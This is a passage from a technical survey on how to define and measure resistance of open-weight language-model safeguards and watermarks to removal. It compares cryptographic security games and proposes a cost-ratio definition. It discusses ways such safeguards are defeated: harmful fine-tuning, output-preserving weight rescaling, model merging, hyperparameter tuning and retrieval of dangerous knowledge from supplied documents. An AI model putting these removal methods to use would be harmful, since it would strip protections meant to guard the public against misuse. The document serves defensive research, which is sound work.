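A certificate of resistance to a single attack is weak evidence of resistance to others, as a toy model shows. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the attacker wants their product to be 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent never changes them, because the slope of the error with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight. The recovery time against that attack is therefore infinite. If the weights start at $a=0$ and $b=1$, the model's output is the same, but one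 update of the right size makes the product 1. An attacker who can nudge the first model's weights before training can also recover it easily.

Rosati and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in BERT-Tiny, a two-layer language model. They taught it to sort news stories, then removed its ability to tell world news from business news. Relearning the distinction took 280 updates, but only 25 after a conversion that left the model's outputs unchanged. In this single pair of runs, trying only the first attack would have overstated the recovery time elevenfold. A network with random weights still hadn't learned the distinction after 1,000 updates. With that as a crude baseline for training from scratch, the removal ratio was at most 0.28 before the conversion and at most 0.025 after it.

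The definition counts updates and leaves out the conversion, which is a form of preprocessing. Rosati and colleagues say that a certificate about computation must specify that cost separately. The quantity a developer would want is then

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\left[\,c_{\text{prep}}(\pi) + c_{\text{update}}(\pi)\,\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\pi)\,\right]$$

where $c_{\text{prep}}$ is the cost of preprocessing and $c_{\text{update}}$ the cost of one update. The attack with the fewest updates may not be the cheapest, because updates differ in size.

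With the expected loss, the definition can also count a safeguard as resistant when an attacker could probably break it by repeating the attack. Suppose that after 100 updates an attack brings the loss to 0 in one run out of ten and leaves it at 1 in the others. The expected loss is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.5 the attack has not succeeded. But an attacker can repeat it and keep the best result. Twenty-two runs, or 2,200 updates, give a 90% chance of at least one success.

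Two other features of the definition make recovery look faster than it would be in practice. First, it counts a low loss on the attack dataset as recovery, although the model may only have memorised that dataset and an attacker usually wants answers to questions that aren't in it. Second, it counts an attack as successful even if it ruins the model for everything else, unless the certificate limits lost usefulness, which Rosati and colleagues treat as optional. A bound that holds despite these features is more reassuring, but it is hard to get. Rosati and colleagues use the definition mainly to show that information removal alone cannot guarantee a recovery time of more than one update.

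### Security games for released weights

Cryptographers usually define security with a hypothetical game. A challenger sets up the system, including its secrets, and gives the adversary whatever a real attacker would see. The adversary computes within stated limits and returns an answer, and the rules define which answers win. The game specifies exactly what the attacker knows, what it may do and what counts as a break.

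An adversary's advantage measures how much better it does than someone who merely guesses. If guessing is hopeless, as with a long secret number, the advantage is just the probability of winning. If the adversary has to say which of two objects it received, guessing wins half the time, so the advantage is

$$2\left|\Pr[\text{win}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

An adversary that is right 50% of the time has an advantage of 0, one that is right 75% of the time has 0.5, and one that is always right has 1. The system is secure if no adversary within the limits has an advantage above some tiny $\epsilon$.

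Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, apply this method to schemes that publish an altered version of a model's weights. Users get the same results from the altered weights, $W'$, as from the original weights, $W$, but should not be able to work out $W$. Some schemes also make $W'$ slow to run, so that the developer can sell the fast version. Yang and colleagues define three games.

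In the weight-recovery game, the adversary receives $W'$ and any public key and returns a guess $W^*$. It wins if the guess is close enough to the original, so its advantage is

$$\Pr\left[\text{dist}(W^*, W) \le \delta\right]$$

Yang and colleagues consider security against exact weight recovery a weak form of security. Training is random and the adversary doesn't have the data, so exact recovery should be difficult even with unlimited computing power. The recovery game is therefore mostly useful for showing that a scheme is broken. TaylorMLP, which its developers had tested at length but never proved secure, failed it. Yang and colleagues recovered more than 99.7% of the protected weights in each of six models, and the largest took under ten minutes and cost $0.22.

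The efficient-inference game gives the adversary $W'$ and an input $x$, and asks for the output that $W'$ would produce. The adversary must find it at a cost $t$ below that of running $W'$ itself:

$$t < \text{Cost}(\text{running } W' \text{ on } x)$$

The explicit limit is the most useful idea here for safeguards. Cryptographers often require only that the adversary run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. Under that rule, an adversary could defeat any scheme by distilling $W'$ into a faster model. Tamper resistance has the same problem, because training a model from scratch also takes polynomial time, so no safeguard could meet a definition that allowed every polynomial-time attack.

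In the indistinguishability game, the challenger trains two sets of weights, $W_0$ and $W_1$, on the same data and releases $W'$, an altered version of one of them. The adversary sees all three and must identify which original was altered, again within a resource limit $t$. If it cannot do better than chance, $W'$ reveals nothing useful about the original weights.

Yang and colleagues prove that a scheme secure in either of the last two games is also secure against weight recovery. They do this by reduction, using a hypothetical adversary that recovers weights to build one that wins the other game. In the efficient inference game, the new adversary recovers $W$ and then runs it on $x$. This works only if recovering $W$ and running it once takes much less time than a single slow run of $W'$. A ten-minute recovery may well take longer than one slow answer, even though it would save time over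 thousands of them. The game would be closer to real use if it spread the recovery time over many inputs.

Yang and colleagues also require $\epsilon$ to be negligible, which in cryptography means that it shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as a security parameter, such as key length, increases. They note that a release scheme's security parameter is usually fixed and implicit, for example in the size of the model. "Negligible" then has no clear meaning for a single model, so a developer would have to give actual numbers for $t$ and $\epsilon$.

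None of the three games captures the removal of a safeguard. An ordinary open-weight release publishes $W$ itself, so the adversary wins the recovery game by returning what it was given. But an attacker who fine-tunes $W'$ into a harmful model without learning $W$ wins none of the games. A definition for safeguards would need a game that the adversary wins by obtaining a model with a harmful ability.

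### The removability game for watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that lets someone with a secret key recognise text from that model. It protects against a different danger from a safeguard, but the attacker's problem is similar: to change public weights so that an unwanted property disappears and the useful ones remain. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, define success as follows:

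1. The challenger generates a secret key.
2. It draws some original content $x$, here the weights of a model, and uses the key to produce a watermarked version, $x_{\text{wat}}$.
3. The adversary receives $x_{\text{wat}}$ and returns a modified version, $x'$.
4. The adversary wins if the detector finds no watermark in $x'$ and the loss of quality, $L(x, x')$, is at most a set limit $\ell$.

The watermark is unremovable if every polynomial-time adversary has only a negligible chance of winning:

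$$\Pr\left[\text{Detect}(x') = \text{false} \ \text{ and } \ L(x, x') \le \ell\right] \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is the security parameter. The quality limit is essential, since otherwise the adversary could replace the weights with zeros. An earlier game for image classifiers in *SoK* (2021) has a similar requirement, that the attacker's model be nearly as accurate as the original.

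Even with the quality limit, an adversary that knew enough about good text could ignore the watermarked model and train its own. Christ and colleagues therefore assume that the adversary is uncertain what good text looks like. They treat the original model as the standard for ideal quality and represent the adversary's knowledge as a probability distribution over possible original models. Assuming this uncertainty rules out an attacker who trains a model from scratch, whom the immunisation conditions also rule out by assuming a lack of money.

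The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which can include a fixed number called a bias. Christ and colleagues watermark a model by adding a random number to each of the $n$ biases, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. These added numbers are the key. They make the model slightly more likely to produce some tokens and slightly less likely to produce others. The detector adds up the key's values for the distinct tokens in a text. The total tends to be high for watermarked text and averages around zero for other text.

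Their first theorem concerns detection from the weights. Let $v$ be the difference between the original biases and the watermarked ones, and let $u$ be the change the adversary makes. To get rid of the watermark, $u$ has to point far enough in the direction of $v$, which means that $u \cdot v$ must reach some constant fraction of $\varepsilon^2 n$. The adversary doesn't know $v$. Christ and colleagues assume that, as far as it can tell, $v$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate. Then $u \cdot v$ is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon\lVert u \rVert$, and the adversary has a non-negligible chance of success only if

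$$\lVert u \rVert \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

Adding the watermark changed the biases by a distance of only about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, so removing it takes a change larger by a factor of almost $\sqrt{n}$. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the factor is around 60, ignoring constants that the theorem leaves open, and a change that large should ruin the model.

This lower bound is valid, but it has little to do with computation. The proof uses only the adversary's uncertainty about $v$, so the bound would apply equally to an adversary with the same uncertainty and unlimited computing power. Removal is hard because the adversary doesn't know $v$, and the bound no longer applies to anyone who learns it.

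The Gaussian assumption is also demanding. By Bayes' rule, it holds exactly for an adversary with no prior knowledge of the original biases. Real attackers would have some idea of them, because ordinary text is evidence of how often a good model should use each token. The measure of quality is questionable as well. The theorem uses the distance between two sets of biases, so adding the same large number to every bias counts as severe damage, even though it leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged.

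The guarantee is narrower still for detection from text, which matters more in practice. The proof covers only adversaries that change the biases in the last layer, while ordinary fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an adversary who succeeded through other changes could use the resulting model to learn how to succeed by changing only the biases, but they leave a formal extension to future work. The proof also requires text with enough distinct tokens, chosen from many plausible alternatives. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the bound on missed detections is too weak to be informative until a text has about 125 distinct tokens, and most of the responses in their tests had fewer than 100.

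The watermark did better in those tests than the bound suggests. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 or more, the detector recognised at least 80% of responses of around 300 tokens from the open model OPT-1.3B. The simulated attackers added further random noise to the biases of a larger version of the model. When this noise was as strong as the watermark, detection stayed above 80% for $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.6. Noise five times as strong defeated the detector, but mainly by making the model so repetitive that its quality score fell from about 60 out of 100 to nearly zero. Random noise is a weak attack, however, because it doesn't use the attacker's knowledge of language.

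In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) tested the scheme on Llama 2 against changes that users make in practice. Storing the weights at lower precision made no noticeable difference. After the model was fine-tuned to follow instructions, the detector caught 96.5% of its news-like text but only 70.7% of its answers to instructions, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Further training on 60 million tokens of web text weakened every watermark they tried, including their own. The largest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models used five times as many tokens.

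Bakshi and colleagues also tried replacing the layer that holds their watermark and training a new one. After 800 million tokens of training, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 352, compared with 15 before the attack. Judging by this attack alone, the watermark would have seemed very hard to remove, but far less training on the existing weights was already weakening it. Taking the minimum over a family of attacks avoids this mistake if the family is wide enough.

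Some attacks, such as merging the weights of two models, involve no training. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) includes merging among the changes a watermark should survive. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports a more durable watermark and finds that merging with the unmarked base model is a good proxy for the worst case. A definition that counts training updates would count none for merging, so it has to count the computation merging requires elsewhere, for example as preprocessing.

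Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, call the theory behind the Christ watermark "partially rigorous" and its assumptions about text strong. Their alternative rests on computational hardness. It draws a new perturbation for each token from a mixture of two Gaussians, with a slight hidden shift on $k$ tokens of the vocabulary. Finding the shift takes roughly $k$ samples with unlimited computation but, if a well-known conjecture holds, roughly $k^2$ for any polynomial-time method. An adversary with a number of samples between the two would have enough information to find the shift but no efficient way to do so. However, the result doesn't directly apply to a fixed file of weights that anyone can download, because it assumes that the secret perturbations change with each token and that the adversary can access most, but not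 all, of the model.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers watermarks that consist of prescribed answers to secret inputs. It formulates their removal as the problem of deciding whether some network of at most a given size agrees exactly with the original on all real inputs but gets at least one secret input wrong. If the precision of the weights is limited, this problem belongs to $\Sigma_2^P$, a class one level above NP. Membership gives only an upper bound on the problem's difficulty, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard. The definition also concerns whether an unmarked network exists, while an attacker cares about how hard it is to find one, and it requires exact agreement when most attackers would accept a much looser match.

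### The missing baseline

Definitions in this literature often leave out the attacker who starts from scratch, with good reason. Kang and colleagues exclude anyone who trains a replacement on the protected model's outputs, because no defence in the weights could stop that. The exclusion makes a definition possible to satisfy, but it also removes the figure that the from-scratch criterion needs as its denominator. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), an early paper on watermarks, does include training time in its assumptions. The table compares the four definitions on this and the other choices.

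| Definition | Unit of cost | Attack family | Usefulness requirement | From-scratch baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunisation conditions | Training steps | Supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples | Stability required, trainability optional | None; the attacker cannot afford it |
| Recovery-time certificate | Updates, with preprocessing stated separately | Any family the certificate names | Optional limit on lost usefulness | None |
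| Weight-release games | Computation, with an explicit limit $t$ in two of the three games | Any algorithm within the limit | The released weights give the same results as the originals | None |
| Watermark removability game | Lost quality, measured as distance between weights | Any polynomial-time algorithm; for detection from text, only changes to last-layer biases | The attacker's model stays close to the original | None; the attacker knows too little about good text |

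## What a hardness definition must specify

A developer could satisfy the definition "Removing the safeguard takes at least as many resources as training a harmful model from scratch" with a safeguard that protects nobody, because it doesn't specify what counts as harmful, what the attacker starts with or which resources to count. No published definition specifies all of this, so the following one is a synthesis. Most of its clauses come from the definitions of immunisation, recovery time and watermark removal, and the comparison with training from scratch comes from Henderson and colleagues. A simple way to test each clause is to leave it out and look for a worthless safeguard that would then pass.

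### Harm and usefulness

An attacker succeeds when a model reaches some threshold on a test of harm. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lets the defender set the threshold and discusses two options. The strict threshold requires the attacked model to be no more harmful than the safeguarded model was before the attack. The lax threshold requires only that it be less harmful than an unprotected model after a successful attack. On a five-point scale, a safeguard that lowered the attacked model's rating from 4.9 to 4.8 would meet the lax threshold. The paper doesn't regard that as a real defence, and suggests the lax threshold only as an early research goal for difficult datasets.

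A threshold can also be too high. If a developer sets it at 95% on WMDP-Bio and the unprotected model scores 80%, attacks that use little compute will all fall short, so a model with no safeguard may pass. Because developers have an incentive to choose a convenient threshold, someone else should set it before the developer builds the safeguard, at a level the unprotected model clearly exceeds. Choosing that level is partly a political decision, since people disagree about what counts as harm.

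The definition must also require the attacker's product to be useful. A file that lists the answers to all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions scores 100% and costs almost nothing to make, with or without the released weights. If the file counted as a harmful model, $A$ and $S$ would both be close to zero and equal, and a model whose refusals can be removed for $10 would have a removal ratio of 1. The attacked model must therefore answer questions it hasn't seen and keep enough general ability to help with a real task.

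A hardness definition should require an attack to preserve the abilities that the harmful task needs, but no others. If the attacked model had to keep every ability it started with, a developer could rig the weights so that harmful training ruined the model's French. Every attack would then count as a failure, even though someone who wants help with a pathogen doesn't need the model to know French.

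### What the attacker spends

A safeguard that blocks only the usual training settings looks strong in tests that use only those settings. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its method, BECON, slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and that the harm score rises when the attacker trains for longer or takes larger steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model protected by a method called TAR. At the smallest of five step sizes, the model scored 31% on WMDP-Bio after 510 updates. At each of the other four, it reached between 61% and 64% within 66 to 126 updates.

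An attacker who happened to choose the best of the five settings would run 66 updates, while one who tried all five would run 844. The larger figure is the fair one for a first attacker, whose failed runs also count. Once someone publishes the best setting, later attackers need only 66 updates. The definition should therefore count tuning and failed attempts, and state what is already public when the count begins.

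A hardness definition must also specify its unit. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as competing measures, and for the largest attack by O'Brien and colleagues, switching between tokens and chip-hours changed the removal ratio fourfold. Cryptographers have similar difficulty measuring the resources needed to attack ciphers, so *GAUGE* (2026) expresses security as a function over a family of cost models instead of a single number. A developer could likewise calculate the ratio in operations, chip-hours and money, and claim only the lowest result.

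### What the attacker has and knows

If a developer immunises a model with one collection of harmful texts and tests it with the same collection, the model may resist only those texts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, found that protection often fell sharply when the attacker's data, training method or starting weights differed from those the developer had prepared for. The definition should let attackers use any data they could realistically get, and both $A$ and $S$ should assume the same data.

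The definition must specify which other models the attacker may use. Developers often publish a base model, which has only been pretrained, alongside a version trained to refuse harmful requests. If the definition barred the attacker from using any other model, the refusing version could pass even though anyone could download the base model instead. Allowing the base model in both calculations wouldn't fix this, because $S$ would then fall to almost nothing along with $A$. The definition should instead treat everything the developer has published as part of the release, which the attacker can use in calculating $A$ but not $S$.

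A secret defence can also look stronger than it is. Rosati and colleagues demonstrated this with the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model of O'Brien and colleagues, which has no safeguard against biological misuse. They rescaled some of its weights without changing its outputs. The median attack then needed 225 updates instead of 125 to reach 60% accuracy on its training questions, compared with 150 for the filtered model. A tester who didn't account for the rescaling would have ranked the unprotected model as more resistant than the filtered one. But anyone who knows about the rescaling can reverse it with as little computation as it took to apply, which is one pass through the affected weights.

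Cryptographers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except its secret key. An ordinary open-weight model has no key, so the definition should assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence. This requirement is hard to meet. In their paper on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues prove that a sufficiently informed attacker can undo a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, by increasing the model's size linearly. They still consider such defences useful for preventing accidents, where nobody is trying to get around them.

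### Probability of success

Some attacks work only occasionally. If the definition counted only attacks that succeed more than half the time, a safeguard could meet it even though a $200 attack removes the safeguard in one run out of ten. Cryptographers often divide the cost of an attack by its probability of success, a measure that *A Time-Success Ratio Analysis of wPRF-based Leakage-Resilient Stream Ciphers* (2015) applies to ciphers. Dividing $200 by 0.1 gives $2,000, which is also the average cost of repeating the attack until it works.

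Repeating an attack helps only if each run has a fresh chance of success. Suppose a developer's method produces a perfect safeguard nine times out of ten and a useless one otherwise. The average over many models would look excellent, but the developer releases only one, and an attack on that model either always works or never does. The probability of success should therefore be measured over repeated attacks on the released model. Rosati and colleagues likewise require some certificates to specify whether they hold for every release, on average, or with a given probability.

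### The from-scratch baseline

Using a model trained from random weights as the baseline prevents a developer from passing the test just because a rival has released an unprotected model for free. The definition should also compare the cost of removing the safeguard with the cost of training from scratch at every level of harm, from the threshold up to the level the model could reach without its safeguard. Suppose a model cost $10 million to train and its safeguard costs $25,000 to remove. If a small model that just reaches the harm threshold also costs $25,000 to train, the removal ratio at that threshold is 1, but an attacker who removes the safeguard gets a far more dangerous model for the same money.

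Since nobody knows the true minimum $S$, a usable definition would name the cheapest known training recipe and the date. That recipe costs at least $S$, so a safeguard that reaches the required ratio against it also reaches the ratio against the true minimum. However, good safeguards may fail. If the recipe costs three times the true minimum, even a perfect safeguard will have a measured ratio of only 1/3, because $A$ cannot exceed $S$.

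### Trainability near the harmful task

A model that cannot learn anything new could satisfy every clause so far. The definition should therefore also require a test of whether the model can still learn harmless tasks, including some close to the harmful one. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends tasks such as turning text into structured data. A safeguard that blocked all further training in biology could easily pass a test made up of such tasks, but it would make the model useless to a laboratory that wanted to adapt it for vaccine research.

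Those are also the tasks that help an attacker most. Let $F_j$ be the cost of teaching the released model harmless task $j$, and $A_j$ the cost of turning the resulting model into a harmful one. An attacker can always do one and then the other, so

$$A \le F_j + A_j$$

If adapting the model for vaccine research costs $100 and corrupting the adapted model costs another $300, then $A$ is at most $400, however well the original resists a direct attack. To keep $A$ high, the safeguard has to survive every kind of cheap harmless training that the definition protects. It also has to survive combinations of them, because an attacker can teach the model several harmless tasks in a row, each closer to the harmful one.

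A safeguard might survive all that training, so this doesn't prove that trainability and resistance are incompatible. But the closer the permitted tasks come to the harmful one, the less an attacker has left to teach, and $A_j$ will usually shrink. "Trainable on all harmless tasks" is therefore too broad. The definition needs a list of tasks and a limit on the extra effort that training on them may take.

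### The assembled definition

Let $W$ be everything the developer has published, including the safeguarded weights, and $E$ everything else the attacker may use: data, documents, software and a full description of the defence. A campaign $\pi$ is all the work an attacker does, from the first tuning run to the final model. It costs $c(\pi)$ in total. With probability $p_h(\pi)$, it produces a model that reaches harm level $h$ and keeps the abilities the harmful task needs. The two costs are then

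$$A(h) = \min_{\pi \text{ using } W \text{ and } E} \frac{c(\pi)}{p_h(\pi)} \qquad\quad S(h) = \min_{\pi \text{ using } E \text{ only}} \frac{c(\pi)}{p_h(\pi)}$$

The safeguard meets the criterion at ratio $\kappa$ if

$$A(h) \ge \kappa\, S(h) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ from } \phi \text{ to } h_{\max}$$

where $\phi$ is the harm threshold and $h_{\max}$ the level that the unprotected model could reach. The safeguarded model must also do harmless work about as well as the unprotected one, and learn each listed harmless task for at most $1+\epsilon$ times the normal cost. At $\kappa = 1$, the weights save the attacker nothing. At $\kappa = 0.5$, they save at most half the cost of training from scratch.

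### Why the gap has to be a number

As with the games for released weights, no safeguard can meet cryptography's usual standard, which requires resistance to every polynomial-time attack, because training from scratch is itself such an attack. The standard also ignores the quantity that matters, which is the fraction of $S$ needed to remove the safeguard. A safeguard that takes a thousandth of $S$ to remove is no different under this standard from one that takes nearly all of $S$, since both amounts are polynomial.

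*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) presents a more precise approach for ciphers. It compares considering only polynomial time to asking whether a problem has a polynomial-time solution without asking how fast that solution is. In concrete security, the analyst states an attacker's resources, such as running time and the amount of encrypted text, and calculates the greatest advantage any attacker with those resources could have.

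Their result for cipher block chaining, a common way to encrypt long messages in blocks, shows what such a statement looks like. If the underlying block cipher is ideal, an attacker who sees $n$ blocks of $l$ bits has an advantage of at most

$$\frac{n^2 - n}{2^l}$$

With 64-bit blocks, the limit is about one in a million after 34 megabytes of text. After 34 gigabytes it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. Bellare and colleagues also describe attacks that come within a constant factor of the limit, so the risk is real. A user can calculate from the formula when to change keys, which would be impossible if the limit were described only as "negligible".

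The corresponding statement for a safeguard is that an attacker who spends $t$ has at most a $t/(\kappa S)$ chance of getting a harmful model. This bound restates the condition $c/p \ge \kappa S$. With $\kappa = 1$, spending 1% of the from-scratch cost gives at most a 1% chance.

Cryptographers have also studied tasks meant to be difficult but feasible. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that senders of email perform a small calculation for each message. It might take the sender ten seconds, while the recipient's computer could check the answer in a hundredth of a second. The delay would hardly be noticeable for a single message, but sending a million would take almost four months of computing time. Like the removal ratio, Dwork and Naor's measure of difficulty is a ratio between two tasks rather than time on a particular machine. They remark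 that there was virtually no complexity theory of such moderately hard functions.

They require that the work not get easier in bulk, so that a thousand messages take about a thousand times as much computation as one. They reject one candidate because some preparation would make all later calculations easy. A safeguard in an open-weight model only has to be removed once, because the attacker can share the resulting model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. If removal costs $1 million and a thousand people want the result, each would pay $1,000 if they split the cost, and anyone who waited for someone else to pay would get it for free. The relevant budget is therefore that of the richest person or group willing to share the model.

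In a scheme that Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, the gap between an eavesdropper's work and the honest users' work grows as the honest users do more. Two people want to agree on a secret over a line that others can hear. One sends $n$ puzzles, each of which takes about $n$ steps to solve and hides a secret and a label. The other picks a puzzle at random, solves it and announces the label. Each has done about $n$ steps. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle hides that label and must solve about half of them on average, which takes about $n^2/2$ steps. If $n$ is a million, the honest users need about a million steps each and the eavesdropper needs about 500 billion.

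Fine-grained cryptography studies gaps of this kind, where honest use might take $n$ steps and an attack $n^{1.5}$ or $n^2$. Its proofs often start from a problem with a familiar polynomial running time, such as finding three numbers in a list of $n$ that add up to zero, which takes about $n^2$ steps by the standard method. The reductions must also be fast, because one that took $n^2$ steps itself could not show that an attack needs $n^2$ steps. A reduction for safeguards would similarly have to use much less computation than $S$.

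The gap needed for open-weight models is far smaller than the one in Merkle's example. If harmless fine-tuning takes as much training as the largest attack by O'Brien and colleagues, pretraining takes about 1,800 times as much. The obstacle is that Merkle's honest users know which puzzle one of them picked, and the eavesdropper doesn't. Some of Dwork and Naor's functions similarly include a secret shortcut, so that an authority can approve legitimate bulk mail. But a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner download the same file and know the same things about it. The gap has to come from the tasks they train the model to do, and nobody has a theory of which harmless tasks can stay easy to train while harmful ones are made hard.

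### One model and no dial

The assembled definition is still flawed because it takes a minimum over all possible campaigns. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) describes the same flaw in definitions of hash functions, which turn long strings into short ones. Some pairs of long strings must produce the same short string, because there are more long strings than short ones. A short program that prints such a pair therefore exists, even if nobody knows how to write it. No fixed hash function is secure under a definition that counts every possible program.

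For an AI model, the equivalent is a program with a complete set of harmful weights stored inside it. For 6.9 billion parameters at two bytes each, the program would take up about 14 gigabytes and print the weights in seconds. Bellare and colleagues count the size of an attacker's program as part of its running time, but 14 billion bytes is tiny compared with the $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations of pretraining. The program doesn't need the released weights, so it reduces both $S$ and $A$ to the work of printing a file. Any safeguard that would otherwise take more work to remove therefore gets a ratio of 1.

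The standard definitions of hardness count the time a program takes to run but not the work needed to find it. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, show that this omission matters. They give strong evidence that programs exist which break widely used ciphers in far fewer steps than the accepted figures, such as $2^{128}$ for AES-128. These programs don't put users in danger, because finding one would take more work than an ordinary attack.

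Hash-function theorists usually avoid the problem by drawing a function at random from a large family, so that no program can contain the answer in advance. This only partly works for models. If a developer retrained with new random numbers, a stored list of changes to the old weights would probably be useless, but a stored harmful model would work just as well as before. The definition therefore has to start from what people know on a given date and count all the work they do after that, including finding the attack.

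Human knowledge is hard to define mathematically. Rogaway suggests stating each theorem as an explicit reduction, meaning a procedure that turns any method of breaking the system into a method of solving a specific problem. If nobody can solve the problem, nobody can break the system, and the theorem does not need to define "hard". The approach works for a single released model, provided someone can find a suitable problem.

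A single model also has no security parameter that its designer could raise to make attacks harder while keeping the computation for honest use small. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the time needed to try every key but adds little to the time needed to encrypt. In one of Dwork and Naor's schemes, the sender needs about $2^k$ attempts and the recipient about $k$ multiplications. At their suggested value of $k = 10$, the sender needs about a thousand attempts, and raising $k$ by one doubles that number.

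Model size is a problematic way to adjust hardness. Glarou and Jaggi found that one safeguard took much more computation to remove from larger models, but a larger model also takes more computation for everyone to run and may be more dangerous, so changing the size changes what the safeguard has to protect. Developers could instead adjust the amount of immunisation training. Casper and colleagues suggest that running such methods for longer, or during pretraining, might increase resistance. This would be a reliable way to adjust hardness if, for example, doubling the training reliably doubled $A$ and left the model as useful as before, but nobody has established such a rule.

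Any parameter for adjusting hardness would also have a maximum, because $A$ cannot exceed $S$. A cipher designer worried about faster computers can keep adding bits to the key, but once $A$ equals $S$, the developer of a safeguard cannot make it any harder to defeat for that model. No one can adjust the safeguard after release, either. Dwork and Naor could tolerate a broken pricing function because the authority would notice the flood of mail and replace the function. Without an adjustable parameter, a developer can claim a particular level of hardness for a particular model on a particular date, but can't promise to make the safeguard as hard to defeat as necessary.

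### Comparing the weights with harmless use

Training from scratch is one possible baseline, and simulation offers another. Cryptographers often show that a system reveals nothing by describing a simulator, a procedure that, without access to the secret, produces everything an attacker could learn. Rogaway credits the idea to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. A definition for safeguards based on this idea would require that someone limited to harmless use of the model could do anything an attacker can do with the weights, using a similar amount of computation.

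Let $G$ be an ideal hosted version of the model that answers every harmless request and no others, and let $S_G$ be the least cost of getting a harmful model with access to $G$ but not to the weights. Someone with access can choose not to use it, so $S_G \le S$. Someone with the weights can run the model for harmless requests too, so $A \le S_G$, as long as each request costs the same in both cases. The simulation form of the criterion is then

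$$A \ge \kappa\, S_G \qquad \text{where} \qquad A \le S_G \le S$$

Any safeguard that meets the from-scratch criterion also meets this one, but the reverse isn't true, because harmless answers can be very useful to an attacker. Suppose a model costs $25,000 to train from scratch. An attacker might use harmless answers from $G$ to train a fairly capable general model for $5,000, then teach it the harmful subject for $200, which makes $S_G$ $5,200. If the safeguard also costs $5,200 to remove, removing it gives the attacker nothing beyond what harmless use provides, although its removal ratio is only 0.21.

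The simulation form suits a developer deciding whether to publish a model or host it, because it measures how much the weights add beyond what a well-guarded service already provides. It also doesn't count general abilities that any useful model would provide as failures of the safeguard. But it depends entirely on what counts as harmless use.

Computer security is a difficult case. Casper and colleagues cite offensive hacking and defensive security as closely intertwined abilities. A model that finds flaws in software helps the owner fix them and helps an intruder get in. If finding flaws counts as harmless, an intruder can pose as the owner and get the same list from the hosted version. The weights then add almost nothing, so a model with no safeguard passes the simulation form. If finding flaws counts as harm, the same model fails the from-scratch criterion, because it can already find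 them when released and $A$ is zero. Together, the two results show that publishing the weights makes little difference, but the model is dangerous either way.

If finding flaws counts as harmful, the safeguard has to block it, and defenders lose one of the main reasons to use the model. A compromise would let the model find flaws but not turn them into working attacks. The intruder could then get the list of flaws from the hosted version and train a small separate model to turn them into attacks. If that cost $500, the simulation form would only require that removing the safeguard from the large model cost about $500. Overlapping skills therefore make the simulation form easier to meet but less protective.

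A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can also acquire it without further training. Casper and colleagues point out that the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. A harm test that excludes such documents would not detect this. If the test allows them, $A$ is close to zero for such questions, while $S$ includes the cost of training a model that can read a textbook, so the safeguard fails the from-scratch criterion.

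Under the simulation form, whether the filtered model passes depends on what the hosted version allows. If the hosted version answers questions about any document a user supplies, having the weights adds nothing and the model passes. If the provider screens documents for dangerous content, the model fails, because someone who has downloaded it can skip the screening. It is uncertain how much the textbook helps with harder tasks. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test in large models.

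## Training a model against simulated removal

Ordinary safety training adjusts how a model behaves at release but does not control how it responds to further training. The attacker's cost, $A$, depends on that response. The oldest way to build in resistance is to simulate the attack before release. The developer fine-tunes copies of the model on harmful data, as an attacker would, and changes the original so that such fine-tuning works poorly.

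### Two nested loops

An inner loop imitates the attacker, and an outer loop changes the weights that the developer will release. One round goes as follows:

1. Copy the current weights and choose an imitation attack, which consists of a harmful dataset, a step size and a number of updates, $K$.
2. Fine-tune the copy for $K$ updates.
3. Measure how well the copy does the harmful task, usually at several points along the way.
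4. Work out what small change to the original weights would have made the copy do worse.
5. Work out what small change would keep the original good at harmless tasks, apply both changes and discard the copy.

The developer repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. In symbols, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\left[L_{\text{block}}(a(\theta))\right]$$

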